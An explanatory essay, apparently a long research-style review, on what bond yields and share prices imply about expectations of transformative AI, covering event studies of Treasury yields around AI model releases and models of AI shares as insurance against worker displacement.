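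Chow and colleagues had tested a milder case, with a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053. Their model still added 2.1 points to the 30-year rate, compared with 3.1 before. They accepted that rates could be consistent with some chance of both transformative AI and a new dark age, but they doubted that investors expected a dark age. Displacement makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it could halve a saver's consumption without a dark age. A 3% rate is therefore evidence against a confident, widely shared expectation of riches, but it does little to rule out that investors expect AI to transform the economy and don't know whether they will gain or lose from it.

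### Would people save less before the end?

Extinction risk can raise interest rates only if people who fear extinction save less. Chow and colleagues found no good direct evidence on this, so they relied mainly on studies of how people respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In an American survey, people who were pessimistic about their survival tended to save less. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

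These people expected to die while the rest of the world carried on, and some could still leave money to their children, which no one could do after an extinction. Surveys from the Cold War would be a closer comparison, but the forum post version of the argument reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, while the paper version reports mostly the opposite. The comparison is also imperfect because many people would survive most nuclear wars and might badly need their savings.

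People may also not react, because reacting would do them little good. Consider a couple with $1 million to spend evenly over 40 years, a γ of 1 and no interest on their savings. They learn that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. Their best response is to raise spending from $25,000 to about $44,000 a year for five years, then cut it to about $22,000 a year if they survive. This large change benefits them only as much as a 4% rise in spending every year would. If millions of couples ignored the news, none would lose much, but interest rates would barely move.

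Getting richer might not discourage saving either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. Expensive life-extending treatments, for example, would give people a reason to save. The 2023 paper concedes that enough new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable to people as they get richer and cancel the effect of growth on rates, though extinction risk would still raise them.

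Trammell has made the same objection, but he thinks it weakens the argument without refuting it. In a comment on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, he notes that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but haven't stopped it. He thinks most investors who foresee faster growth in their own consumption will expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them.

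### Are bond traders thinking about AI?

A price can only reflect forecasts that someone is willing to trade on. The hedge fund trader reported in early 2023 that nobody in the interest-rate markets discussed AI as a cause of much faster growth. According to the trader, these markets rarely price in events more than a year or two ahead. If they began to price in faster growth from AI, central banks might cut short-term rates or buy bonds to protect the economy from a sudden rise in borrowing costs.

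Chow and colleagues replied that government bond markets are among the largest and most efficient in the world, and that some big investors already took AI seriously, including Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion for a technology fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Inattention is a weaker explanation now that Federal Reserve policymakers debate AI's effect on interest rates. But if traders look only two years ahead, bond prices could still fail to reflect AI that they expect in the 2030s.

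### Shorting long-term bonds

Someone who thinks the market underestimates AI can sell long-term bonds short and profit if rates rise. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a three-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of American government bonds by about $1 trillion.

A bet on higher interest rates pays only if other investors change their minds about AI while money is still useful. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* shows why by working backwards. An asset that pays out the day after transformative AI has made money useless is worth nothing to its final owner, so nobody would knowingly buy it from the previous owner, and so on back to the present. The bet therefore requires the public to come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives, and to save less as a result.

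The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*. Traders who foresee a pandemic profit when everyone else notices it. But if AI kills everyone suddenly, prices never correct and the traders who were right never profit. Low rates are therefore almost no evidence about that danger. A commenter replied that growth and accidents might both increase for some years before any catastrophe, which would give rates time to rise. The trade depends on such a gradual transition.

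A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when interest rates rise by one point. Suppose an investor sells short $100,000 of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20. If real rates rose by three points, the bonds' price would fall by about 45%, and the investor would make about $45,000. The fall is smaller than the 60% you get by multiplying 20 by three, because each further point takes less off the price.

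Waiting for rates to rise costs money. A short seller has to pay the bond's interest to its lender, usually with a fee, and receives interest on the cash from the sale. If the difference is 1.5% of the position a year, ten years of waiting cost $15,000. If rates rise at the end of the tenth year, the profit after that cost is $30,000. If they still haven't moved by then, the investor has lost $15,000.

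Suppose the investor sees a 30% chance that rates rise in year ten while money is still useful, a 30% chance that AI makes money useless first, and a 40% chance that nothing happens. The second case adds nothing to the expected benefit because money is useless in it. If a dollar is worth the same in the other two cases, the expected benefit is 0.3 × $30,000 minus 0.4 × $15,000, or $3,000.

Rates would rise in this example because investors expected to be rich or dead, so an ordinary investor would probably also expect to have less use for money. If a dollar were worth half as much to that investor when rates rose, the expected benefit would be −$1,500. For a clerk about to lose her job to AI, a dollar might be worth twice as much, and the benefit would be $12,000. The short position is therefore a bet on mispricing for most investors. It could be a hedge for the clerk, or for a safety donor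 who could use the money in time, but only if rates rise in a boom that displaces workers. They might fall instead, according to Maresca's newer model.

Rates could also fall first for reasons unrelated to AI. A one-point drop would cost this investor about $22,000 and might force them to close the position. Borrowing to enlarge the bet makes this worse. One commenter noted that a fund with a triple-leveraged short position in long-term government bonds had lost about 85% over the ten years to early 2023.

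Shorting ordinary bonds adds the risk of being wrong about inflation. If AI made goods cheaper, expected inflation could fall as real rates rose, and bond prices might not move. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) records a rise in the yield from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% in early October, enough to cut the price of a typical 30-year bond by about 15%. A short seller would have gained from that fall in price, but would have lost a third of the gain by 23 November, when the yield was back down to about 5.3%.

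### Borrowing long

Someone who thinks rates are too low can also borrow at a fixed rate for decades and spend the money now. This works even if no one else changes their mind. In an extreme example from Chow and colleagues, a borrower who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year can take a $10 loan at no interest and expect to repay only $5. They suggest donors could fund AI safety work this way.

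Few people can borrow on such terms. As commenters on the post pointed out, banks rarely make large unsecured loans that fall due in 15 years or more. A 30-year mortgage comes closest. The researcher Carl Shulman reported in 2023 that investors who expected transformative AI soon liked cheap mortgages. But the payments start immediately, so a worker who borrowed because they expected abundance could lose the house if AI took their job first. Shulman also said these investors mostly bet on AI through shares rather than interest rates, because they expected higher returns from shares.

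For most households that already own bonds, holding short-term ones is simpler. In early December 2026, the two-year American government bond yielded 4.86% and the 10-year 5.07%, so choosing the shorter bond meant giving up about 0.2 percentage points a year. If both yields suddenly rose by three percentage points, the 10-year bond would lose about 20% of its value and the two-year bond about 5%. The owner of the two-year bond could soon reinvest at the higher rate, and no lender could force a sale in the meantime.

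## How bond yields moved when AI models were released

Many things besides AI affect the level of real yields, but a change over a few weeks is easier to interpret if investors learned something about AI in those weeks. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured how US government bond yields changed around the release of new AI models.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 30 dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. For each one, the researchers tracked the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before the release to 30 trading days after it. They also tried a shorter window of 15 days on each side. Both windows start before the release because news leaks. For example, the evaluation group METR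 received GPT-4.5 a week before the public.

The windows overlap because there were so many releases in 38 months. A day might be the twentieth after one release and the fifth before another, and a simple average would count that day's full change in yields toward both. The researchers instead fitted a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of the effects of all the releases whose windows include that day. They then added up the estimated daily effects to get the total change over a window.

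A new model can disappoint investors. To separate good news from bad, the researchers used Metaculus forecasts of when someone would announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

Bond yields move all the time, so the study estimated how often changes this large would occur by chance. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. The time-shift test keeps the real dates but shifts the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025, which lack enough later data. The rank-correlation test ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved,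 then measures how well the two rankings match.

### What happened to yields and shares

On average, yields fell around a release, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. It was concentrated in the 17 releases around which the forecasted arrival of general AI moved to an earlier date.

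The table gives each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no connection with yields. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. These values account for the study's testing of many bonds at once.

| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
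| All releases, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All releases, rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence for all the releases together is borderline. Doubling the p-value to correct for picking the better of the two windows raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. The result for the 17 good-news releases is stronger, at 0.014 after doubling. But a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other do not prove that the groups differ. The rank correlation tests more directly whether better AI news goes with lower yields, and it supports the link only in the shorter window. The longer window includes more unrelated news, which could be hiding a link there.

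A few unusual dates could have produced the result. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Leaving out any one date made little difference, but without certain sets of two or three, the fall in yields was no longer statistically significant. The result for the good-news releases also held at longer maturities when the researchers allowed for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

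An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases are close to a fresh test. Yields again fell around that year's good-news releases, but there were only nine, so the estimate is imprecise.

Share prices responded much less clearly than bond yields. Apart from brief periods early in the window, the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved about as much as they did around random dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), however, found a response by comparing companies. Over three trading days around the 29 releases by leading AI developers, shares that had recently been most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive ones by about 1.1%, after adjusting for market movements. The gap was about 0.3% around the 36 releases by other developers. Such a small difference is easy to miss in the price of one volatile share over 12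 weeks.

### Why the study used bonds

A share's price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they place more value on future money, and the price alone doesn't show which. A Treasury bond that promises a dollar in 20 years pays the same dollar whatever happens to profits. If the government is sure to pay, the bond's price is the average of the stochastic discount factor, which is the value investors place today on a dollar in each possible future. When yields fall and bond prices rise, that average must have risen.

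This could happen in two ways. Investors might expect to need money more in futures where it is still useful, or they might think extinction and abundance are both less likely, so money is more likely to remain useful.

To test the second possibility, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay out on the same date. If investors raise their estimate of the chance that money will still be useful in 20 years from 80% to 84%, and nothing else changes, both bonds become 5% more valuable and the ratio of their prices stays the same. In the data, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones at long maturities, and the change was marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more. Lower odds of extinction or abundance therefore cannot be the only cause.

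Changes in the odds of extinction or abundance could still be an important cause of the fall in yields. The ratio would also rise if investors expected less inflation, which makes ordinary bonds more valuable but has little effect on inflation-protected ones. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The changed odds could in principle explain all of that fall, and lower expected inflation could explain the rest of the fall in ordinary yields.

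### Slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes

The simplest interpretation applies the interest-rate equation to one investor who represents the whole economy. The researchers looked at the real interest rates that bond prices imply for loans that start in ten years, by which time AI might have changed long-term growth. Those rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per model release.

If investors had become less certain about long-term growth, rates should have fallen more for longer loans, because errors in a growth forecast build up over time. Rates fell by about the same amount for each length of loan, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. The remaining explanations are lower expected consumption growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance), or a mixture of the two. To explain the whole fall alone, expected annual consumption growth would have to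 drop by about 0.049 percentage points per release, with a γ of 2, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to drop by about 0.098 points.

Neither explanation is easy to believe when the changes are added up over 30 releases. The first means that expected growth fell by 1.47 points. If γ is 0.5, which is close to the estimate from 89 countries, it fell by almost 6 points, and most investors could not have expected that much growth to begin with. For the other explanation to hold, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 2.93 points in total. Investors would have had to think in 2022 that the chance was at least that high, then lower it as AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

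### How good news about AI could lower yields

Yields could also fall while investors became more optimistic about total growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may own few such assets and depend on wages that AI would reduce. Good news about AI then lowers the consumption they expect, so they want to save more. If their γ is 2, they need to expect only about 0.5% less consumption ten years from now for the 10-year yield to fall by 0.1 percentage points.

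That is a believable response to one release, but the model fits a small response better than one that adds up to almost three points. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, the model's effect on yields is muted at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI quickly. There is also little sign that ordinary households are saving out of fear. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that the American saving rate is near its historical low and that two economists at the Minneapolis Fed doubt households are planning around AI at all. Bond prices may still reflect such fears if wealthier or professional investors have them.

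Another explanation is that the wealthy save more during an AI boom, which pushes interest rates down without anyone becoming poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero models this.

Government bonds could also become safer. In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Growth that was 0.1 points faster would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. They estimate this would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in.

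The 10-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points over three days around the 17 releases they studied, and by 0.09 points over 15 days. They estimate that a rise of only about 0.01 points a year per release in investors' forecast of productivity growth would explain this. An upward revision that small is much easier to believe than the large downward ones in the simple model.

The government might not keep the extra revenue, though, because Congress could cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO adds that higher transfer payments could offset some of the gain, which seems likely if AI displaced many workers. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear change around the releases in the price of insurance against an American default, which is another reason for doubt. But that insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, so investors could still have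 become less worried that the government would inflate its debts away.

None of these explains why yields failed to rise around the 13 releases that moved forecasts later. Even those releases may have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around these releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But forecasters had put that probability above 95% since late 2023, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

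### Open models had the opposite effect

All 30 releases in the main sample were closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covered 24 closed releases and 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| | Closed releases | Open-weight releases |
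|---|---|---|
| 30-year ordinary Treasury yield | Fell 0.13 to 0.18 points | Rose 0.11 to 0.15 points |
| 30-year inflation-protected yield | Fell 0.07 to 0.10 points | Rose 0.07 to 0.09 points |

These are changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, but the difference between the two was clear for ordinary bonds (p below 0.01). When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the changes roughly cancelled out.

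This makes it harder to treat falling yields as a response to AI progress in general, since open and closed models use similar technology. Open models may spread the gains more widely, which would give buyers of safe bonds less to fear. They may also let more companies build their own AI systems, and so increase borrowing. Or the dates may have coincided with unrelated market movements.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This conflicts with the main result from the 30 closed releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the good-news dates, but the result was less statistically significant. The results may differ because the studies used different releases, and neither sample is large enough to settle the disagreement.

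### Yields rose over the same years

PIMCO studied 43 days with major AI model releases between January 2023 and 2026. The real rate that markets implied for the five years starting five years later fell by about one percentage point in total on those days, but rose by about two points on all other days, so it ended the period higher. PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors require for making one long loan instead of a series of short ones.

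Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, removed the term premium from bond yields to estimate the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across the three-day windows around AI news, while the natural rate rose by about one percentage point over the first half of the decade.

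Borrowing for data centres could still have raised rates gradually. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how this borrowing adds to the supply of long-term bonds. Companies borrow over months, so much of the effect would fall outside a three-day window, and its size is uncertain. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that AI companies' bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when investors see the two as similar, and that many of these companies have recently had to pay a larger premium over Treasury yields.

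### What an investor can do with the result

The study is evidence that some bond investors react to AI, but it doesn't show how likely they think transformative AI is. Yields could have fallen because they expect slower growth, faster growth with fewer winners, or faster growth that helps the government pay its debts.

Buying bonds before a release is not an easy trade either. Yields usually start falling a couple of weeks before the release, when outsiders may not know the date, and an investor would have to guess whether the model will beat expectations. Ordinary movements in yields are also much larger. Between February and October 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield rose by roughly ten times the average fall around a release.

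The result matters more for anyone already shorting long-term bonds as a bet on AI. If the bonds have a duration of 20, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields costs about $2,000 on a $100,000 short position. So far, this bet has tended to lose money on good news about AI from the leading closed developers.

A clerk who fears displacement might consider the opposite position and buy long-term inflation-protected bonds. If she held $100,000 of bonds with a duration of 20, a one-point fall in yields would cover only about a twentieth of the $420,000 that a permanent 40% pay cut could cost her. A three-point rise would lose her about twice as much as that fall would gain. Yield moves around the model releases up to 2025 are weak evidence about whether yields would rise or fall in a much faster AI boom, so she shouldn't rely on these bonds as her main hedge.

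## How AI risk can raise or lower the price of AI shares

A Treasury bond pays the same amount however AI turns out, but the dividends on an AI share could grow enormously if AI advanced. The price investors will pay for those dividends depends on how badly they would need the money then. If AI advances made investors poorer, they would bid up AI shares as insurance and accept a low average return. If the advances made them richer, the extra dividends would be worth less to them, and they would buy AI shares only at a price low enough to give a high average return.

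A high price alone is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year. If dividends grow by 4% a year and investors require a return of 8%, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $25. The price doubles to $50 if investors want the share as a hedge and accept a 6% return. It also doubles if they still require 8% but expect dividends to grow by 6%. Someone who pays $50 earns 6% a year if the price reflects hedging, and 8% if it reflects faster growth that does happen. If that growth doesn't happen, the price falls back towards $25 and the buyer loses up to half their money.

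### Innovation that leaves shareholders behind

The hedging argument predates the AI boom. Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, studied how innovation affects people who already have jobs and own companies. New firms take business from old ones, and older workers' skills lose value. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, an earlier version of the paper, describes innovation as increasing total output but reducing these people's share of it. They can't insure themselves by trading with the next generation of founders, who haven't started their companies yet. The researchers call this danger displacement risk, and it applies to any innovation.

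Some shares offer partial protection. Growth shares are expensive relative to a company's current profits or assets because investors expect the company to expand, while value shares are cheap by the same measures. According to Kogan, innovation displaces the average growth company less than the average value company. Investors in the model therefore accept lower returns on growth shares. Growth shares did earn less than value shares over long periods. Gârleanu and colleagues also found support for the model when they compared the consumption of households from different generations.

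In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) extend the argument to people of the same age. Innovators keep part of the value of their ideas, and nobody can sell a claim on ideas they haven't had yet, so an investor who owned shares in every innovative company would still miss some of the gains. The researchers estimated the value of new ideas from how share prices reacted to patents. When that value rose, growth shares tended to beat value shares, the market as a whole did worse, and inequality in consumption, income and wealth increased.

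Displacement risk would produce these correlations, but they cover innovation in general. A start-up could displace a listed company that leads in AI today. The listed company's shares would then fall just when its owners were losing income elsewhere.

### Chen's model of AI shares as insurance

Chen applies the idea to a singularity, defined as a sudden leap in AI that raises output but takes income away from ordinary investors. One household represents everyone who sets prices on the stock market. A separate group of AI owners holds private stakes that the household can't buy. Consumption grows by 2% in an ordinary year, and each year there is a small chance p of a singularity, which has the following effects:

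- Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. The household therefore consumes 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of what it did before.
- AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large.
- Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

With a γ of 4, the household values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much (0.75^(−4)) after its consumption falls by 25%. AI shares pay most in the future where the household most needs money.

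The price-dividend ratio is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend. If a singularity left this ratio unchanged, it would equal A ÷ (1 − A), where

A = β × (1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × 3.16 × G]

Here β reflects impatience and is 0.96, g is the ordinary growth rate of 2%, and ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. The value of a dollar after a singularity is 3.16, and G is the factor by which dividends grow, 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for others. If p is 0.5% and there is no extinction risk, A is about 0.946 for AI shares and 0.917 for others, which gives ratios of about 17.5 and 11.1.

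The figure for AI shares is an approximation. Once AI companies receive 32% of all dividends, another singularity can't increase their share as much, so investors would pay less per dollar of dividends than before. Allowing for this lowers the ratio to 15.5. In the table, the ratios for 0.5% and 1% come from Chen, and the other figures follow from the same equations.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | Expected return, AI shares | Expected return, other shares | Return on a safe asset |
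|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 7.3% | 9.9% | 10.4% |

The model's safe returns are far above the real yields of about 3% that investors can get, so only the differences between assets are informative. Even shares other than AI shares earn less than a safe asset in the model, because their dividends also rise when the household is poor. In reality, shares have earned much more than safe assets, but the model leaves out recessions and the other ordinary risks for which investors want compensation. The results suggest that hedging could reduce the return on AI shares by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year relative to other shares.

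Extinction risk shrinks the price gap between AI shares and other shares, because a dividend is worthless if nobody is alive to collect it. Suppose a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one singularity in five kills everyone. The ratio for AI shares then falls from 26.5 to 20.5, while the ratio for other shares falls from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares lose more because more of their value comes from the years after a singularity.

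Chen's evidence that actual prices behave this way is weak. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 between 2015 and 2026. But the Nasdaq also contains companies unrelated to AI, the S&P 500 contains many AI companies, and faster growth in profits explains part of the difference.

AI agents wrote the paper, apart from its preface and most of an appendix. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. According to the preface, Proposition 3, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written because it holds only without extinction risk. The agents meant to check the paper missed the error. The prices don't depend on that proposition, and anyone can recalculate them from the equations.

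### Why private stakes and taxes affect the price

The household loses because it can't buy the AI owners' stakes, which include founders' shares and claims on companies that don't exist yet. If the household could buy them, it might keep its full share of consumption and become 50% richer in a singularity. An extra dollar would then be worth only a fifth as much to it as before. With a p of 0.5%, the price-dividend ratios would be about 9.3 for AI shares and 9.1 for others, so the gap would nearly disappear.

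If this model is right, a large flotation such as Anthropic's could reduce what investors will pay for other AI shares as insurance, because it would give them a more direct hedge. Investors who can already buy private stakes may do better still, because in the model in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Panageas and Garleanu, 2017), private assets protect against displacement yet earn more than public ones.

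Redistribution would have a similar effect. Chen considers a tax on the AI owners after a singularity that multiplies output by ten but halves the household's consumption. A 30% tax rate would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the money collected were wasted. Investors who expected such a policy would need AI shares less. A government that made a believable promise to share the gains could therefore lower the price of AI shares without changing the companies' profits.

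### What the insurance costs

In Chen's model with a p of 0.5%, $10,000 in AI shares earns about $200 a year less on average than the same amount in a safe asset. Whether giving up that $200 a year is worthwhile depends on how an investor's own losses compare with those of the household that sets the price. The next table uses the same γ of 4 and values a dollar at 1 if no singularity happens.

| Investor | Consumption after a singularity | Value of a dollar then | Expected benefit per dollar in AI shares | Expected benefit per dollar in a safe asset |
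|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Halves | 16 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Typical shareholder | Falls 25% | 3.2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Person with a secure pension | Unchanged | 1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Engineer at an AI developer | Doubles | 0.06 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

The typical shareholder gains nothing by buying a few more AI shares, because the price already reflects that shareholder's fears. The clerk should still buy some, while the engineer should own fewer than the typical shareholder.

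### Booms that make investors richer

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use company spending to reach the opposite conclusion about returns. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the researchers estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. If AI equipment lasts four years, spending $155 billion a year maintains a stock worth $620 billion. The researchers assume that companies want capital in proportion to their productivity. On that assumption, the $2.45 trillion they expect the five companies to invest from 2024 to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

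The researchers allow for up to two more booms of this size by 2030 and then a 4% yearly chance of another. They derive the 4% from share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 sold for about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of about 1%. The researchers assume that investors require an 8% yearly return, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. But if investors wanted these shares as a hedge and accepted a 6% return, the same price would imply dividend growth of only 5%.

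In the model, one investor represents the whole economy, so nobody is displaced. Suppose AI has become the entire economy and a boom raises everyone's consumption by 93%. With risk aversion (γ) of 3, an extra dollar is worth about a seventh as much after the boom. A 4% chance of a 93% gain adds about 3.7 percentage points to the average yearly return on shares. Investors value those 3.7 points at only about half a point, because the gain comes when they are already rich. They require the remaining 3.2 points as extra return for holding shares.

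The table shows the safe rate and the equity premium (the expected excess return on shares as a whole) for a γ of 3.

| Case | AI's share of output | Safe real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | – | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| No further boom by 2030 | 8% | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| One further boom by 2030 | 19% | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Two further booms by 2030 | 39% | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI becomes the whole economy | 100% | 4.16% | 3.53% |

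The paper's main result comes from the last row, where the premium is about 3 points higher and the safe rate about half a point higher. While AI remains only part of the economy, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.61 points. The researchers say both approaches understate the full effect because neither captures how consumption would gradually catch up after a boom.

These premiums are for the whole market, and AI shares would be more exposed. If AI shares gained 93% in a boom, they would need to earn about half a percentage point more than a safe asset when AI made up 8% of output, and about two percentage points more when it made up 39%.

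### What reverses the sign

The two models differ mainly in what happens to the people who set prices. Changing one number in Chen's model shows how much this difference affects the results. In each row, p is 0.5% and total consumption still rises by 50% in a singularity.

| Part of its share that the household keeps | Change in its consumption | Value of a dollar afterwards | Return on AI shares minus safe return |
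|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −25% | 3.2 | −2.0 points |
| Two-thirds | None | 1 | 0 |
| All of it | +50% | 0.2 | +1.0 point |

Wealthy people own most shares, and many of these people depend little on wages. They also own the companies that would save money by replacing workers. Wachter and Wachter's assumption is therefore more believable for the average dollar in the stock market than for the average person. But these investors could still lose if most of the gains went to private companies or to founders they had never backed.

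Investors might also care about their position relative to others. In the model of Kogan and colleagues, an investor whose consumption rises by 10% while everyone else's doubles may still feel worse off. Such investors would pay for AI shares as insurance against a boom, even one that would make them richer.

### Optimism that leaves capital behind

In these models, investors know the true odds. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, considers what happens if investors are too optimistic for a while.

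As AI capital takes over work in Caballero's model, more income goes to owners of capital, who save more of it as they get richer. Their savings eventually make it cheaper to fund a large stock of AI capital. The economy can therefore settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. If it starts with a little and investors price shares correctly, it stays there. It moves to the high-capital state only if investors overestimate returns for a time and bid up share prices, which encourages companies to build more AI capital.

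Call the overestimate x. If actual returns keep failing to confirm it, investors gradually learn, and after t years it has shrunk to

x = x₀ ÷ (1 + h × t)

where x₀ is the initial overestimate and h measures how fast they learn. With an initial overestimate of 4 percentage points and an h of 0.5, investors still expect 2 points too much after two years and 1 point too much after six. If companies have installed enough capital before the optimism fades, share prices ease down and the economy keeps growing towards the high-capital state. If they haven't, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it started. Modest optimism that lasts can succeed where stronger but briefer optimism fails.

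Share prices fall in both cases. AI could transform the economy and still disappoint people who bought shares during the boom, much as the internet became important after the dot-com crash. Actual returns are low during the build-up, while interest rates are high because companies need so much funding. Caballero uses illustrative numbers and does not estimate how much AI capital would be enough.

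Wages in this model never fall below their pre-boom level, because companies install ordinary equipment alongside AI. After a crash, workers lose only the raises they got during the boom. A clerk therefore wouldn't need AI shares to protect her pre-boom wage, and she would have reason to avoid them at the peak, because other investors had overpaid.

### The case that prices are simply too high

Share prices could also be too high because AI will never earn enough to justify the investment. Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, argues that AI's net effect on productivity will be small, because people have to check its work and fix its errors. Storm also points to four immediate dangers: AI companies running short of cash, a price war with cheaper Chinese models, losses on private loans, and high inflation combined with slow growth.

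Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which around 80% reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. That is good evidence that the gains had been slow to arrive by early 2026, but weak evidence of what newer systems will do. Storm's forecast of small gains also relies partly on the outdated claim that language models cannot reason. The financial argument is stronger, because a capable technology can still be unprofitable if competition pushes prices down to cost.

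Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending could be a mistake. The 2.7-fold boom is what managers appear to expect, and managers can be wrong, as they were when they overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest in a race where each hopes to take most of the market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the implied boom still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This doesn't rule out a bubble, because several companies could make the same mistake.

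Ordinary measures of value don't settle the question either. Storm reports that by spring 2026 Nvidia's price-earnings ratio (its share price divided by yearly profit per share) had fallen to where it was before ChatGPT, and that Microsoft's was below 20 for the first time in a decade. O’Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, notes that American technology profits have grown so fast that valuations have fallen even as share prices rose. But those profits may not last. A share that earns $5 and sells for 20 times earnings costs $100. If profits fall by 40% and the ratio stays the same, the price falls to $60, even though the share never looked expensive.

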